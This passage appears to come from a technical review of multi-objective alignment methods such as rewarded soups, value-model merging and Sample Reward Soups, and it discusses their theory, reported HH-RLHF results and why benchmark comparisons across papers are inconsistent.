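With only two rewards, the user's weights cancel out of the published formula for how far to shrink the loss. For a user with 0.1 on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness, the same token has a weighted advantage of −0.7, so ordinary training would make it less likely. The lenient version gives it 0.2 instead, which makes it more likely. Tan and colleagues prove that this bias disappears as training settles, but their proof assumes that the gains that trigger it fade. They acknowledge that it could last much longer in noisy training.

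The results were still good. At equal weights on HH-RLHF, a language model rated the answers of their Llama-3.1-8B policy 5.71 out of 10 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness. The equal-weight soup scored 4.03 and 8.33. Picking one of the two specialists at random for each prompt would have averaged 4.68 and 8.59, better than the soup on both goals.

With a model of about one billion parameters, the soup did even worse on the proxy reward for helpfulness. It scored −1.20, below both specialists (−0.35 and 1.04). If this figure is right, there is a barrier between the specialists even under the looser definition of connectivity. The problem was much smaller under the language-model judge, which scored the same soup between the specialists on both goals. Either way, beating such a soup is weak evidence of how the method compares with a well-made one.

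### Merging value models and search gradients

Two other methods keep the averaging but apply it to something else. *Merge and Guide* first merges policies into a base model. It then merges value models, which estimate the reward a partly written response will eventually receive, and uses the result to steer the base model as it generates text.

Averaging is better justified for value models than for policies. For a fixed policy, the expected value of a weighted sum of rewards is exactly the weighted sum of their expected values, so averaging the value models' outputs is correct when each model is accurate for that policy. Averaging their parameters only approximates this, so connectivity still matters. Steering also adds computation to every response.

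*Sample Reward Soups*, presented at ICLR in 2026, works on image diffusion models and requires no training. At each denoising step, it generates and scores samples to estimate a search gradient for each reward, the direction that should lead to higher-scoring images. It then averages these gradients using the preference weights. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients at the same point, so the averaging is exact when the searches for different rewards coincide and becomes approximate as they move apart. Early in the process, while the searches are still close, the method saves computation by sharing scored samples between them. The remaining search must be repeated for every image, whereas a soup needs training only once.

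### How papers benchmark soups

Nearly all these papers use soups as a baseline. Evolutionary Soups and MAESTRO evaluate answers mainly with the training rewards, although Kong and colleagues checked some BeaverTails answers with a language model and Lee and colleagues re-scored their answers with new reward models. Golan and colleagues used separate scorers, and Tan and colleagues gave a language model's grades priority over the proxy rewards. None of these comparisons relies on human judges. Tan and colleagues add that the field has no accepted way to test whether a response matches a user's preference weights.

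The tests also cover only two or three goals, the range where reward weighting takes the least compute and a population of 40 gates can still cover the front. Kong and colleagues expect their method to need a larger population for more goals. The language models had at most eight billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about specialists trained from much larger models.

Researchers who propose a competing method usually run the soups themselves, with λ = μ and the settings they chose for their own experiments. A rival method can do badly under such conditions, as Lee and colleagues found when they re-implemented MO-ODPO, which also writes preferences into the prompt. They tuned its main settings, but its policies barely responded to the weights. The original work, with a larger model and full fine-tuning, had reported a wide front, so Lee and colleagues attribute the failure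 to their own set-up.

Even the ranking of two standard baselines, rewarded soups and Rewards-in-Context, changes from paper to paper. On summaries, Rewards-in-Context had about twice the hypervolume of soups in *Bone Soups* and led 1.32 to 0.92 in Lee and colleagues' tests. In Kong and colleagues' tests, however, soups averaged 0.665 and Rewards-in-Context 0.585. On HH-RLHF, soups were far ahead in *Bone Soups*, but Rewards-in-Context scored higher with Tan and colleagues' judge, 6.49 to 6.18. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the models, rewards and measures differ, but they make it hard to tell how much of a new method's lead over soups would remain if another group tested it.
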